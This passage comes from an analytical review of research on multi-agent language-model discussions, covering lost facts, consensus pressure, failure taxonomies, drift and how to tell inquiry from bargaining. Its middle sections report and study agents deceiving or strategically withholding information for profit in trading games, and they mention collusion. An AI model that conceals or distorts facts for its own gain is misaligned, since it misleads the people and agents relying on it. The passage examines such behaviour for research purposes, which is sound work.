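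The paper reports even larger losses, of 61% to 85%, for individual agents, but these figures are misleading. The measure divides the number of original facts an agent still mentions by the number of distinct facts in its original set and latest message combined. An agent that starts with three facts, keeps them all and adds six from its colleagues would score 3/9, a loss of two thirds, even though it has pooled the information perfectly.

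The groups' final answers are better evidence that the missing facts matter. Wan and colleagues gave groups of agents dilemmas that had a clear verdict and that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Some of these errors may have other causes, since the single model might also have failed on a second try, and the agents in the groups had to defend assigned sides.

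The agents' stances converged as facts dropped out of the discussion. Wan and colleagues measured this convergence with entropy, which is highest when the agents split evenly between yes and no and zero when they are unanimous. Entropy fell steadily over the rounds for GPT-4.1. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on whose messages each agent could read, the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards what the model already believed, but a model may also give the same answer both times because the evidence supports it.

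Agreement doesn't seem to cause the loss of facts. Agents instructed to be stubborn kept their opposing stances much longer but dropped facts at about the same rate. If agents gave up facts as concessions to reach a deal, stubborn agents should keep more of them. Mixing models did not solve the problem either. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical news facts, close to the 56.2% average of the three single-model groups.

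### Private and public decisions

A group can also overlook its members' judgements. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 workplace decisions in which agents could proceed, block, or send the case for review. All four agents received the same facts and first decided alone. They then read comments attributed to the other agents, made what the researchers call a public decision, and guessed what the others privately thought. Finally, they learned the others' actual private decisions and chose again.

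In one case, a bank must decide whether to allow a $5 million transfer routed through newly created anonymous wallets. The right answer is to review the transfer, but the comments tend to favour approving it. One is that the client has supplied all the required documents, and another is that unusual patterns are normal in this business.

In a separate check, the researchers told agents that most of the others supported the wrong option, but gave them no comments. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each condition and how often agents wrongly guessed what most of the others thought.

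| Model | Alone | After the comments | Told of a wrong majority | After seeing private decisions | Wrong guesses about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 70.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 78.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 49.0% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 63.4% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
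| Phi-4 | 76.0% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 47.0% | 33.1% | 62.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 56.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 26.1% | 77.1% | 55.6% |

All nine models did worse after reading the comments. In 9.8% to 47.3% of cases, depending on the model, at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone, but at most one did after reading the comments. Neutral comments reduced most models' performance far less.

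Sheshanarayana and colleagues call this phantom consensus, a public agreement that the members' private judgements don't support. The experiment doesn't show that agents privately disagreed but went along with the group, as the name suggests. The agents hadn't written the comments, which were the same whatever the agents had decided, and their "public" decision had no audience. Each agent was just asked for a decision after the comments, without being reminded of its earlier one. An agent that changed its answer may have found the comments persuasive.

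The wrong guesses largely result from the study's design. The researchers told agents to infer the others' views only from the comments, which they had written to hint at a wrong answer, so an agent that read the hints correctly would guess wrong. If misjudging the others caused the bad decisions, the models that guessed worst should also have lost the most accuracy. Instead, they tended to lose less (a correlation of −0.69 across the nine models), though Qwen 2.5 7B accounts for most of that correlation.

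Six of the nine models did worse after reading the comments than after reading that a majority favoured the wrong option, which suggests that the arguments in the comments influenced them more than the wish to agree. The recovery in the fifth column is also less impressive than it looks, because the four agents were copies of one model. An agent that saw the others' private decisions mostly learned what it would have decided alone.

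### Withholding or omission

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines *strategic withholding* as concealing or distorting relevant information for one's own gain at the expense of others or of the whole system. The HiddenBench agents had no such motive in the evacuation task, and simple omission explains their results well. Each leader earned $1 for choosing correctly and another $1 if all the others did too, so keeping quiet could only lose them money. When the agents were told to share facts, accuracy rose sharply, although they were offered nothing in exchange.

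But agents that have no reason to withhold information can't show what agents would do if they had one. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave agents a reason. Three traders each received private clues that together determined the answer to a yes-or-no question, and they traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A trader who revealed a clue too early would help the others trade on it. In some markets, the traders could post public comments, and they could also write private notes to their later selves.

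In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average shorter than the private notes. Galanis calls this hoarding, but notes that contain an agent's reasoning will normally be longer than an announcement. The timing of disclosures is more informative, and it suggests that if traders were withholding clues for profit, they did it badly. They were more likely to reveal their clues truthfully in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which markets of different lengths ended. They did this even in markets that ran for nine rounds, where revealing a clue in round 3 could still cost them money. They also did not become more open at their own last chance to trade, when revealing a clue could no longer hurt their profits.

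Telling the agents to plan for future profits had no clear effect on what they revealed. They became more deceptive when given summaries of earlier results, including what had been profitable, so the deception may have been partly strategic. These experiments used small and mid-sized models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. A later round with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more accurate prices in all but the hardest markets. But prices can be accurate even when traders aren't candid, because a trade can reveal a clue that the trader never mentions.

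Agents may also fail to share information when sharing has no downside and they have nothing to gain by keeping quiet. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models shared more once they earned a bonus for every truthful delivery, and even sent facts that nobody had requested. These models had been able to share before the bonus, so their earlier failure to do so is harder to explain as an oversight. The paper suggests they may have treated the task as a competition. If so, their instructions to cooperate had not fully determined what kind of dialogue they were in.

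Sometimes an agent has nothing to share because it never looked for information. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one agent must pay to obtain information that another needs. It separately measures whether the first agent obtains the information, whether it passes it on, and whether the second agent uses it. HiddenBench gives every agent its facts, so it doesn't measure whether agents would obtain them on their own.

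To tell whether agents in the evacuation task withhold facts or merely overlook them, the researchers could offer the leader who knows about the dam a bonus if the group chooses West City, then compare how often it mentions the dam with and without the bonus. As a check, they could offer the same bonus to the leader who knows about the fire, which has no bearing on West City. If only the first leader mentioned its fact less often when offered the bonus, the agents would be withholding. The researchers should also ask the first leader directly what it knows about the river upstream, because an agent that had merely overlooked the fact would have no reason to evade the question.

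## What annotators find in failed discussions

Most of the experiments so far set up one kind of failure and measured it. Researchers can also collect discussions that ended in a wrong answer and label what went wrong. The largest such collection has no label for bargaining and almost no quarrels. This is limited evidence that agents rarely turn from inquiry to bargaining or quarrelling, because the researchers chose the main categories in advance and none of them concerns the kind of dialogue.

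### 3,211 wrong answers

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 discussions on eight sets of questions about finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The groups typically had three, five or seven agents, running open models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Most tasks used multi-agent debate, and agents saw one another's answers, reasons and stated confidence. A discussion ended when all the answers matched. If they still differed after five rounds, a moderator chose one. Of the 3,543 discussions that ended with a wrong answer, the researchers kept the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round.

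GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, summarised each of these transcripts and gave it three to eight short tags for what had gone wrong. Programs and models merged similar tags and sorted them into six parent categories that the researchers had specified beforehand. The 26 subtypes within these categories came from the tags, with some editing by hand, and three of the largest are divided further. One discussion can have many labels.

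| Parent category | Share of failed discussions | Commonest subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | Persistent wrong framing after correction (62.1%) |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Premature consensus (59.6%) |
| Coordination | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure (42.9%) |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | Failure to find or match evidence (22.3%) |
| Reasoning and understanding the task | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption or guessing (23.8%) |
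| Communication | 14.2% | Contributing little or nothing (5.8%) |

The 94.9% rate of recovery failure follows almost directly from the definition. A recovery failure occurs when an error or disagreement appears and the group doesn't repair it or keep the better answer. In most of these tasks, a discussion went past the first round only if the agents' answers differed, so at least one agent was wrong from the start. Every discussion in the collection also ended with a wrong answer. Nearly all of them therefore contain an error that nobody repaired, and it is odd that 5% lack the label. This figure alone can't support Pitre and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is failing to correct mistakes rather than making them.

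### Where a bargain or a quarrel would go

None of the labels describes bargaining. The closest, "unresolved conflict masked by agreement", is a subcategory of premature consensus and covers 153 discussions (4.8%). It would fit a discussion in which agents agreed by trading concessions without resolving their disagreement, but also one in which an agent stopped objecting.

The closest label to quarrelling is "dogmatic disagreement or refusal to revise", which applies to five discussions. It covers stubbornness, and there is no label for insults or attacks. Obstruction, deliberate or not, is much more common. In 26% of the failures the group kept switching or splitting between answers, in 20% it noticed a disagreement but didn't resolve it, and in 23% an agent answered "unknown" and the group never recovered a proper answer. These groups overlap. Little of this looks deliberate. More than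 a third of the "unknown" answers across all discussions were blank responses, which suggests a technical fault more than a refusal to cooperate.

A behaviour can be common even if its label is rare. The sycophancy label, defined as agreeing with or deferring to others instead of evaluating a claim independently, applies to one discussion out of 3,211. Yet 1,053 discussions have the label "social convergence without verification", which covers agents that agree because others agree. The two definitions describe much the same behaviour. The sorting procedure gave each tag one label, so when two labels overlap, nearly all the cases can end up under one of them. Some cases that fit "dogmatic disagreement" may have ended up under "failed recovery after disagreement" in the same way.

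The tagging instructions given to GPT-5.4-nano may also have influenced the counts. They included ten example tags, such as "premature consensus" and "failed recovery", but none about bargaining or quarrelling. Models tend to reuse the examples they are given.

To check the list, Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate each of 200 randomly chosen failures. The annotators first described what went wrong in their own words, without seeing the labels. When the researchers matched these descriptions to the list, 98.1% of the errors fitted a parent category and 93.4% fitted a more specific label. The annotators later chose labels from the list themselves, and they agreed fairly well. The number of labels they had in common, divided by the number chosen in total, was 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for specific labels.

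So the list already held most of what annotators noticed unprompted. That is some evidence against frequent bargaining, since annotators who saw agents trading concessions would probably have mentioned it, and at most 6.6% of their descriptions fell outside the specific labels. But the labels are broad, and the researchers matched descriptions to them after the annotators had finished writing. If someone wrote "they settled on a figure in between so that they could finish", the researchers could match this to premature consensus and count it as covered. High coverage means that few errors fall outside every category, but the categories may not separate the errors that matter here.

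Bargaining was also unlikely in these discussions, because no agent had a stake in any answer and most questions called for a name, a letter or a program, which left no midpoint to settle on.

### Successful discussions contain errors too

Errors in failed discussions are hard to interpret without knowing how often they also occur in successful ones. Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 multi-round discussions that ended correctly, excluding programming tasks. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

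| Discussions with this error | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any recovery error | 37% | 94% |
| Any consensus error | 51% | 93% |
| Any coordination error | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Any communication error | 35% | 18% |

Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a flawed reading of the question after someone has offered a better one, is 7.5 times as common in failed discussions as in successful ones. Reasoning errors are equally common in both, which fits the view that successful groups also make mistakes but correct them.

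Again, some of the difference follows from how the label is defined. A group that keeps its wrong reading to the end will rarely produce a right answer, so few successes could have that label. The annotation also differed, because GPT-5.4-nano had to explain why failed discussions failed, whereas for successes it listed any errors it could support with quotations, without knowing the outcome. Pitre and colleagues think this explains why communication errors appear more often in successes, and they interpret only large gaps. But a model that has to explain a failure may also be quicker to call an agreement premature, which could produce a large gap too.

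The paper's appendix contains a better comparison. To train a warning system, the researchers used 152 pairs of discussions, each with one correct and one incorrect outcome on the same question. A newer model labelled all 304 discussions without knowing the outcomes and found premature consensus in 134, "split nearly evenly" between correct and incorrect discussions. Premature consensus therefore hardly distinguished failures from successes when one annotator applied one definition to both groups. The definition was stricter this time, and the labels were only moderately consistent, since two labelling runs agreed on 81% of discussions. Even so, the result casts doubt on the claim that premature consensus is 3.5 times as common in failures.

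The warning system used only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, not the text of the messages. It gave advance warning in 69% of the discussions that reached premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were right. GPT-4.1-mini, which read the messages, did barely better than chance. Who holds which answer seems to predict this kind of error better than a small model's reading of the arguments does.

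### After the first exchange

Errors peaked in round two, when agents first read one another's answers. Most errors in round one came from misreading the question or reasoning badly. In round two, errors of consensus became more common, and later rounds had a larger share of failed corrections.

Pitre and colleagues call the first exchange a critical point, at which individual mistakes can become the group's mistakes. Agents that answer alone can't agree too early or ignore a correction, so those errors could not have appeared before then. The collection also contains only discussions that reached round two, and fewer reached each round after that. Some peak in round two would therefore appear even if the agents' behaviour never changed, so the peak on its own doesn't show a shift from inquiry to a worse kind of dialogue.

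The agents' confidence also rose, by 10.5 points out of 100 in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended in a correct one. Confidence can therefore rise without a contest like the one between Prasad and Nguyen's debaters. The groups that ended up wrong started lower, at about 79 compared with 88, so their confidence had more room to rise. Agents that see others adopt their answer also have some reason to be more confident in it, although in these discussions the others were often wrong too.

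Access to documents reduced failures far more than any change to the group. On two sets of questions that require combining several sources, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Assigning roles made no detectable difference. Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but did not reduce errors.

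Larger groups were worse at listening to a minority that had the right answer. In groups of three, an initially correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of discussions, and the group overrode a correct minority in 11.4%. In groups of seven, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. As with the teams that diluted their expert, the reason could be that a lone agent has less weight in a larger group.

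### When the score falls

Agents can also reach a good answer and then lose it. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this *problem drift*. Three agents with different expert roles, all running Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments, discussed each task for seven rounds and gave a joint answer after every round. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one. The measure, called FOCUS, is the change in score from one round to the next:

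FOCUS in round *r* = score after round *r* − score after round *r* − 1

These changes add up to the latest score minus the first, so a discussion has drifted if its score ever falls below the first one. Despite its name, problem drift therefore doesn't measure whether agents have left the problem. Agents that stay on the question throughout still count as drifting if they talk themselves into a worse answer.

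According to the paper's abstract, agents drifted in 76% to 89% of discussions on generative tasks, where they write a text, and in 7% to 21% of those on complex tasks. The results table gives slightly different figures, with a lowest generative rate of 74.6%, for summaries. The 21% comes from a test of following instructions, while the rates on multiple-choice questions were about 7% to 16%.

These rates are hard to compare. An answer to a multiple-choice question scores 0 or 1, so a group drifts only if it abandons a right answer. A text is scored on its similarity to a reference text, and almost any rewording changes that score a little. If the seven drafts of a summary were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the first draft would score lowest one time in seven. In the other 86% of discussions, some later draft would score lower than the first, and the discussion would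 count as drifting. The high rates for generative tasks are therefore about what rewording alone would produce.

Comparing the first and last answers shows more clearly that something is wrong, because luck would produce as many gains as losses. Losses outnumbered gains on all ten tasks. The gap was wide for translation, where scores fell in 70% of discussions and rose in 13%, but narrow for some other tasks, such as GPQA, where 8.7% fell and 8.1% rose. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two rounds, so much of the damage probably occurred after they had an answer and could have stopped.

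In Becker and colleagues' study, eight experts looked for the causes of drift in excerpts from 170 drifting discussions. Each excerpt contained the six messages around a fall in score. The experts marked a lack of progress in 35% of excerpts, low-quality feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis, in 25%. They marked only 21% as going off topic or not following the task, and found none of the listed errors in 17%. They did not read discussions that hadn't drifted, so a lack of progress may be just as common in those, especially since agents had to keep talking after they had agreed.

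The labels also combine behaviours worth separating, so a quarrel and an exchange of compliments could get the same labels. "Low-quality feedback" includes both excessive criticism and excessive agreement, and "lack of progress" includes both repetition and unproductive disagreement.

Becker and colleagues tried to correct drift by adding an agent that advises the others when the score falls. According to the abstract, this prevented 31% of drift, a figure the paper's conclusion gives for weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro questions, the number of drifting discussions fell by 19%, from 49.0 to 39.7 out of 373. Rerunning the bad round instead reduced the number further, to 35.7.

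In that test, the program used the correct answers to decide when to intervene. Without them, a language model had to detect the drift, and only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but its published error rates imply that only about 2% of the cases it classified were drift, so never raising an alarm would have been about 98% accurate. Seven rounds of discussion lowered the Llama agents' accuracy by 4.65 points, and detecting and rerunning bad rounds reduced the loss to 2.59. Stopping after the first round would have avoided the loss, but also given up the few answers that improve later.

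### Withheld information, ignored input and derailment

Many groups of agents divide up a job, such as writing software, and pass work to one another instead of all answering the same question. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known list of failures for such systems, called MAST. Annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five systems running older models such as GPT-4o, and noted failures as they found them instead of starting from fixed categories. The list has 14 failure modes in three categories: bad specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

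Three of the misalignment modes are relevant to discussions. *LumiMAS* (2025), which uses the list to monitor agents, describes derailment as deviating from the intended goal, information withholding as failing to share critical data, and ignored input as disregarding what other agents contributed. All three are uncommon. Derailment makes up 7.4% of failures, ignored input 1.9% and withheld information 0.8%, according to the rates in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

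The last figure may be low, even though unshared facts explained most of the errors in the hidden profiles, partly because withholding is hard to spot. An annotator can notice that an agent left out a fact only if they know the agent had it. The designers of a hidden profile know this because they handed out the facts, but someone reading a long transcript about software may not. These agents also had less to withhold. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. That paper lists failures among agents that work for different people and hold private information, where an agent may have a duty to its client to withhold a fact. It also adds failures that MAST lacks, including collusion.

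*ToMAS* (2026) explains the whole category of misalignment as a failure to keep track of what other agents know, intend or are supposed to do. An agent that doesn't realise its colleague lacks a fact will leave it out without meaning to conceal anything, although the word "withholding" may also suggest a motive.

MAST has no failure mode for bargaining or compromise. When Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to classify the group that settled on a forecast of 0.35 for the actress's nomination, they found that no single mode fitted it well.

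The way the annotators reached agreement may have made such omissions more likely. On the first five transcripts, three annotators agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. They then redefined, merged, split and deleted failure modes until they reached 0.88. This is a sensible way to make a list reliable, but it favours failures that readers can easily recognise. If annotators can't agree whether a concession was a trade or a change of mind, the obvious solution is to use a broader label that covers both.

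Other researchers have found the categories harder to apply. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators using four categories derived from MAST reached a kappa of 0.62 when choosing the main category for each failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that LLM judges given the same definitions also disagreed about the details of what had failed.

### Right answers abandoned

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) counted changes of answer in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, so they needed no list of labels. Groups of three agents, running GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in various combinations, answered questions alone and then discussed them for two rounds. The table compares a majority vote on the first answers with one taken after discussion, for six of the ten groups.

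| Accuracy before → after discussion, % | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
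| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, and the largest losses involve Mistral, a weak model. On MMLU, three copies of Mistral ended at 24.4%, about the same as guessing among four options. Factors other than persuasion, such as answers in the wrong format, may have contributed.

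Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it, which Wynn and colleagues see as a sign of social influence. But switching can be reasonable then. Working alone on CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o-mini was right 74.8% of the time and Llama 57.0%. Suppose GPT meets two Llama agents that agree on a different answer. If all three err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong options, the Llamas' answer is right about 65% of the time and GPT should switch. If the models share the same misconceptions, the Llamas' agreement is weaker evidence and GPT may do better to keep its answer. An agent can't tell from the messages whether the errors are independent or shared.

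Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage agreement for its own sake by telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents still abandoned at least as many correct answers as before, and in many cases more. Perhaps they hadn't been agreeing in order to please, or perhaps the payoff didn't influence them, just as time pressure and alternatives didn't change the price GPT-4o-mini settled at in the house sale.

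In the larger collection, by contrast, discussion helped more often than it harmed. Pitre and colleagues found that a wrong initial majority became a right final answer in 20.7% of cases, while a right majority became a wrong answer in 3.6%. Ethics questions were the exception, with 3.3% changing from wrong to right and 12.3% from right to wrong. Some of the recoveries may have been easy. On the medical questions, the initial majority was right in 7% of discussions and the final answer in 63%, but very few of the gains came from an agent that had been right at the start. Many agents had probably begun with "unknown" and later supplied an answer. The groups also had a moderator, more rounds than those of Wynn and colleagues, and in some cases documents to consult.

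### Comparing the lists

The table shows the labels in each list that come closest to bargaining, quarrelling or deadlock. The numbers count different things, so they can't be compared across columns.

| Behaviour | Pitre and colleagues (of 3,211 discussions) | MAST (share of failures) | Becker and colleagues (of 170 excerpts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading concessions | No label | No label | No label |
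| Quarrelling | Dogmatic disagreement: 5 | No label | Part of two broader labels |
| Going round in circles | Oscillating consensus: 834 | Step repetition: 15.7% | Lack of progress: 60 |
| Agreeing too early | Premature consensus: 1,913 | Premature termination: 6.2% | Part of low-quality feedback: 45 |
| Ignoring others | Corrective signal ignored: 494 | Ignored input: 1.9% | Part of low-quality engagement: 25 |
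| Keeping facts back | Poor information sharing: 29 | Information withholding: 0.8% | No label |
| Leaving the task | Question misinterpretation: 351 | Derailment: 7.4% | Task non-compliance: 35 |

In all the lists, groups often repeat themselves without making progress. The lists differ most on premature consensus, which dominates one list and has only a rough equivalent in MAST. The difference probably comes more from the systems studied than from the annotators, since agents that divide up a programming job seldom have to agree on an answer.

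All three lists omit bargaining, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because nobody gave the annotators or models a label for it, and a model drafted the labels on two of the lists. In round four of the bridge committee's discussion, the corrosion agent stopped disputing the traffic figures in return for having the north bridge named first. Someone using the list of Pitre and colleagues would probably label this trade "unresolved conflict masked by agreement". The insults that followed would come under "failed recovery after disagreement". The same two labels could apply to a committee whose corrosion agent had merely run out of arguments and whose members had then politely failed to agree.

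To find out whether these agents bargained, one could start by rereading the 153 discussions with that first label and noting whether any agent offered to agree on one point only if another agent gave way on a different one. Even a few such cases would show that agents without opposed interests sometimes bargain. Finding none would be less conclusive, because the car buyers and sellers, who were certainly bargaining, often conceded without getting anything in return.

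## Telling the kinds of dialogue apart in a transcript

Researchers could easily add a label for bargaining to these lists. Applying it would be harder, because an agent can write the same sentence in an inquiry and in a negotiation.

### One exchange, two readings

Suppose the bridge committee needs the thickness of a girder. The corrosion agent's survey gives 6 millimetres. The load agent estimates 10 from how far the bridge sags under a lorry. The corrosion agent writes, "I could accept 8 if you accept that it was raining during the survey." The load agent replies that this seems fair and that the weather record does mention rain. The corrosion agent suggests reporting 8 and moving on, and the load agent agrees.

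| Message | Coded as inquiry | Coded as negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 millimetres, if it was raining | Inference: damp makes the gauge read low, so the 6 needs correcting upwards | Offer: a higher figure in return for an excuse for the survey |
| The record mentions rain | Checks the premise | Accepts the offer and finds a respectable reason for it |
| Report 8 and move on | States the conclusion | Closes the deal |
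| Agreement | Prefers a corrected measurement to its own estimate | Gives up 2 millimetres as its side of the deal |

Both codings fit every message. A conditional offer is a sign of bargaining only if neither claim supports the other, and here that depends on whether damp makes this gauge read 2 millimetres low. Nobody in the exchange mentions this, so a coder would have to find out how damp affects the gauge.

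*Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* describes a similar problem with two invented conversations about where to eat. Harry prefers a Thai restaurant, Jane an Italian one and George a fast-food place. In both conversations, Harry says that Thai food is healthy because it has lots of vegetables. In the first, he is trying to persuade the others, and the remark answers Jane's point that Italian food is healthy. In the second, the three are deliberating, and the remark only adds a fact about one of the options. The friends have the same tastes in both conversations, but they choose the Thai restaurant in the first and the Italian one in the second. According to the paper, an observer may be unable to tell which type of dialogue is under way, and the participants themselves may disagree about it.

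A longer stretch of conversation gives more evidence of which kind of dialogue it is. Harry makes the whole case for the Thai restaurant when he is persuading, but when he is deliberating he proposes the Italian one himself because it is closer. A coder who knew each agent's first answer could look for agents that volunteer evidence against it, as people do when they care more about the question than about their own answer. But bargainers also concede points, so this is only a clue.

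*Negotiation versus deliberation* (2014) looks for criteria to distinguish the two in the *superordinate speech act*, the speech act that organises the sequence around it. In the girder exchange this is presumably the first message, since the other three respond to it. A coder would then have to classify only that message, though it would be the hardest of the four to classify.

Coders also need to know whether Walton's dialogue types describe real conversations or set ideals for them, which *Negotiation and Deliberation* criticizes him for leaving unclear. If inquiry is an ideal, a careless discussion can fall short of it without becoming another type of dialogue, and a coder who must choose one of six types will report shifts that did not happen.

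### Arguing and bargaining in human talks

Political scientists faced this difficulty long before language-model agents existed. They distinguish *arguing*, in which speakers give reasons for what is true or right, from *bargaining*, in which they exchange demands, threats and promises. The political theorist Jon Elster popularized the distinction through his work on constitutional assemblies.

Arguing and bargaining are hard to separate in practice. Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) tried to develop a way of recognising arguing in international negotiations, and found that people gave reasons in every phase. Purely truth-seeking talk was as rare as pure bargaining. Müller's *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen* also treats the two as ideal types that real negotiators unavoidably mix.

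In *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig*, a 2017 commentary on two decades of this research, Risse calls it misleading to count the two kinds of speech act, because reasons nearly always outnumber threats and promises. One well-placed threat may have more effect than a hundred clever arguments. An argument can also be effective in the middle of a negotiation. Risse thinks this happened in June 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev consented to a united Germany's membership of NATO.

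The same would happen with a committee of agents. If 28 of its 30 messages give reasons, one offers a trade and one accepts it, 93% of the messages would be counted as arguing, even though the trade may have determined the whole report.

Arguments can also be a way of bargaining. Risse calls using arguments to advance one's own interests *rhetorical action*. The driving agents may have done this when they cited evidence while privately noting that they were pushing. Someone who codes only whether a message gives a reason can't tell this apart from inquiry.

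The situation may predict the kind of dialogue better than the wording does. Holzinger (2005), in *Context or Conflict Types*, coded the speech acts in two German cases, a mediation over waste management and a parliamentary debate on embryonic stem cells. Both the type of conflict and the institution in which people met had an important influence on whether they argued or bargained. Two cases are too few to establish how much each factor contributes in general. With agents, though, an engineer controls both factors and can change one at a time, for example by giving the agents opposed interests while keeping the voting rule the same.

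According to Risse, researchers moved on from sorting utterances to asking under what conditions arguments succeed. He borrows the political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff's image of "islands" of persuasion within negotiations. This suggests coding stretches of several messages, which is also necessary for finding a sustained shift.

### Seven types in three classes

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DICE-BENCH*, used Walton and Krabbe's scheme to generate conversations, not to classify existing ones. They were testing whether a model could pick out the details of a task, such as a hotel booking, from a group chat. They had agents with invented personalities write 1,800 chats among two to four speakers, and assigned each chat to one of three classes: quarrels; inquiry and information-seeking; or persuasion, deliberation and negotiation.

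Merging the types makes sense for testing hotel bookings, but these classes would be nearly useless for finding harmful shifts. A dialogue moves into the third class whether an inquirer starts to argue for an answer or starts to trade concessions, although only the inquirer who trades concessions has abandoned the evidence. A deliberation that turns into hard bargaining stays in the same class. Each chat also has a single label, so a change halfway through would not show.

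GPT-4o checked the class of each finished chat as part of a quality filter, which removed only 30 of the 1,800. Jang and colleagues say the filter removed a chat only if GPT-4o both misclassified it and gave it a low score for quality, so GPT-4o could have misclassified many more than 30. The chats were also written to fit a class, and were probably easier to sort than conversations whose type changes without anyone intending it.

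### Winning when the other side gives up

A coder has less to guess if a program tracks the kind of move in each sentence. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built such a program, PERSUASIO, using rules for persuasion that the logician Henry Prakken published in 2006. The rules allow six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving supporting reasons, asking a neutral question, conceding and retracting. The program keeps a list of the statements each debater is committed to. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

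The debaters write ordinary sentences without labelling their moves, and a language model classifies each sentence. In a test on 60 sentences, the classifiers' F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was about 0.6 when averaged over the six moves. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question", and GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the researchers left "why" out. This confusion makes it harder to identify the type of dialogue, because a challenge ("why") is typical of persuasion and a neutral question is typical of information-seeking.

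Thirteen students and nine systems based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The researchers ranked the debaters by wins under the formal rules, and also had 3,234 people compare short excerpts and choose the more persuasive speaker. The nine systems took the first nine places in the public's ranking, but a student came first in the formal ranking, and five of the top ten there were students. The system ranked first by the public, a version of GPT-4o with several specialised agents and a store of past arguments, came thirteenth in the formal ranking.

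Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are rhetorically fluent but weaker in logic, but the formal ranking doesn't quite measure logic. Nothing in the program checks whether a premise is true or supports its conclusion, and a debater that never concedes or retracts cannot lose, however bad its arguments are. Each model decided for itself when to give up, and the prompts for the multi-agent systems ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A system may therefore have placed low because it conceded readily, which could be a virtue in an inquiry. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in willingness to concede. They report no margins of error for the ranks.

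The rules also have no move for an offer. If the corrosion agent used PERSUASIO, the program would have to record "I could accept 8 if you accept that it was raining" as a concession or a claim, and the condition would be lost. A system built for persuasion doesn't need a move for offers, but without one its record can't show a change to bargaining.

### Fourteen declared acts

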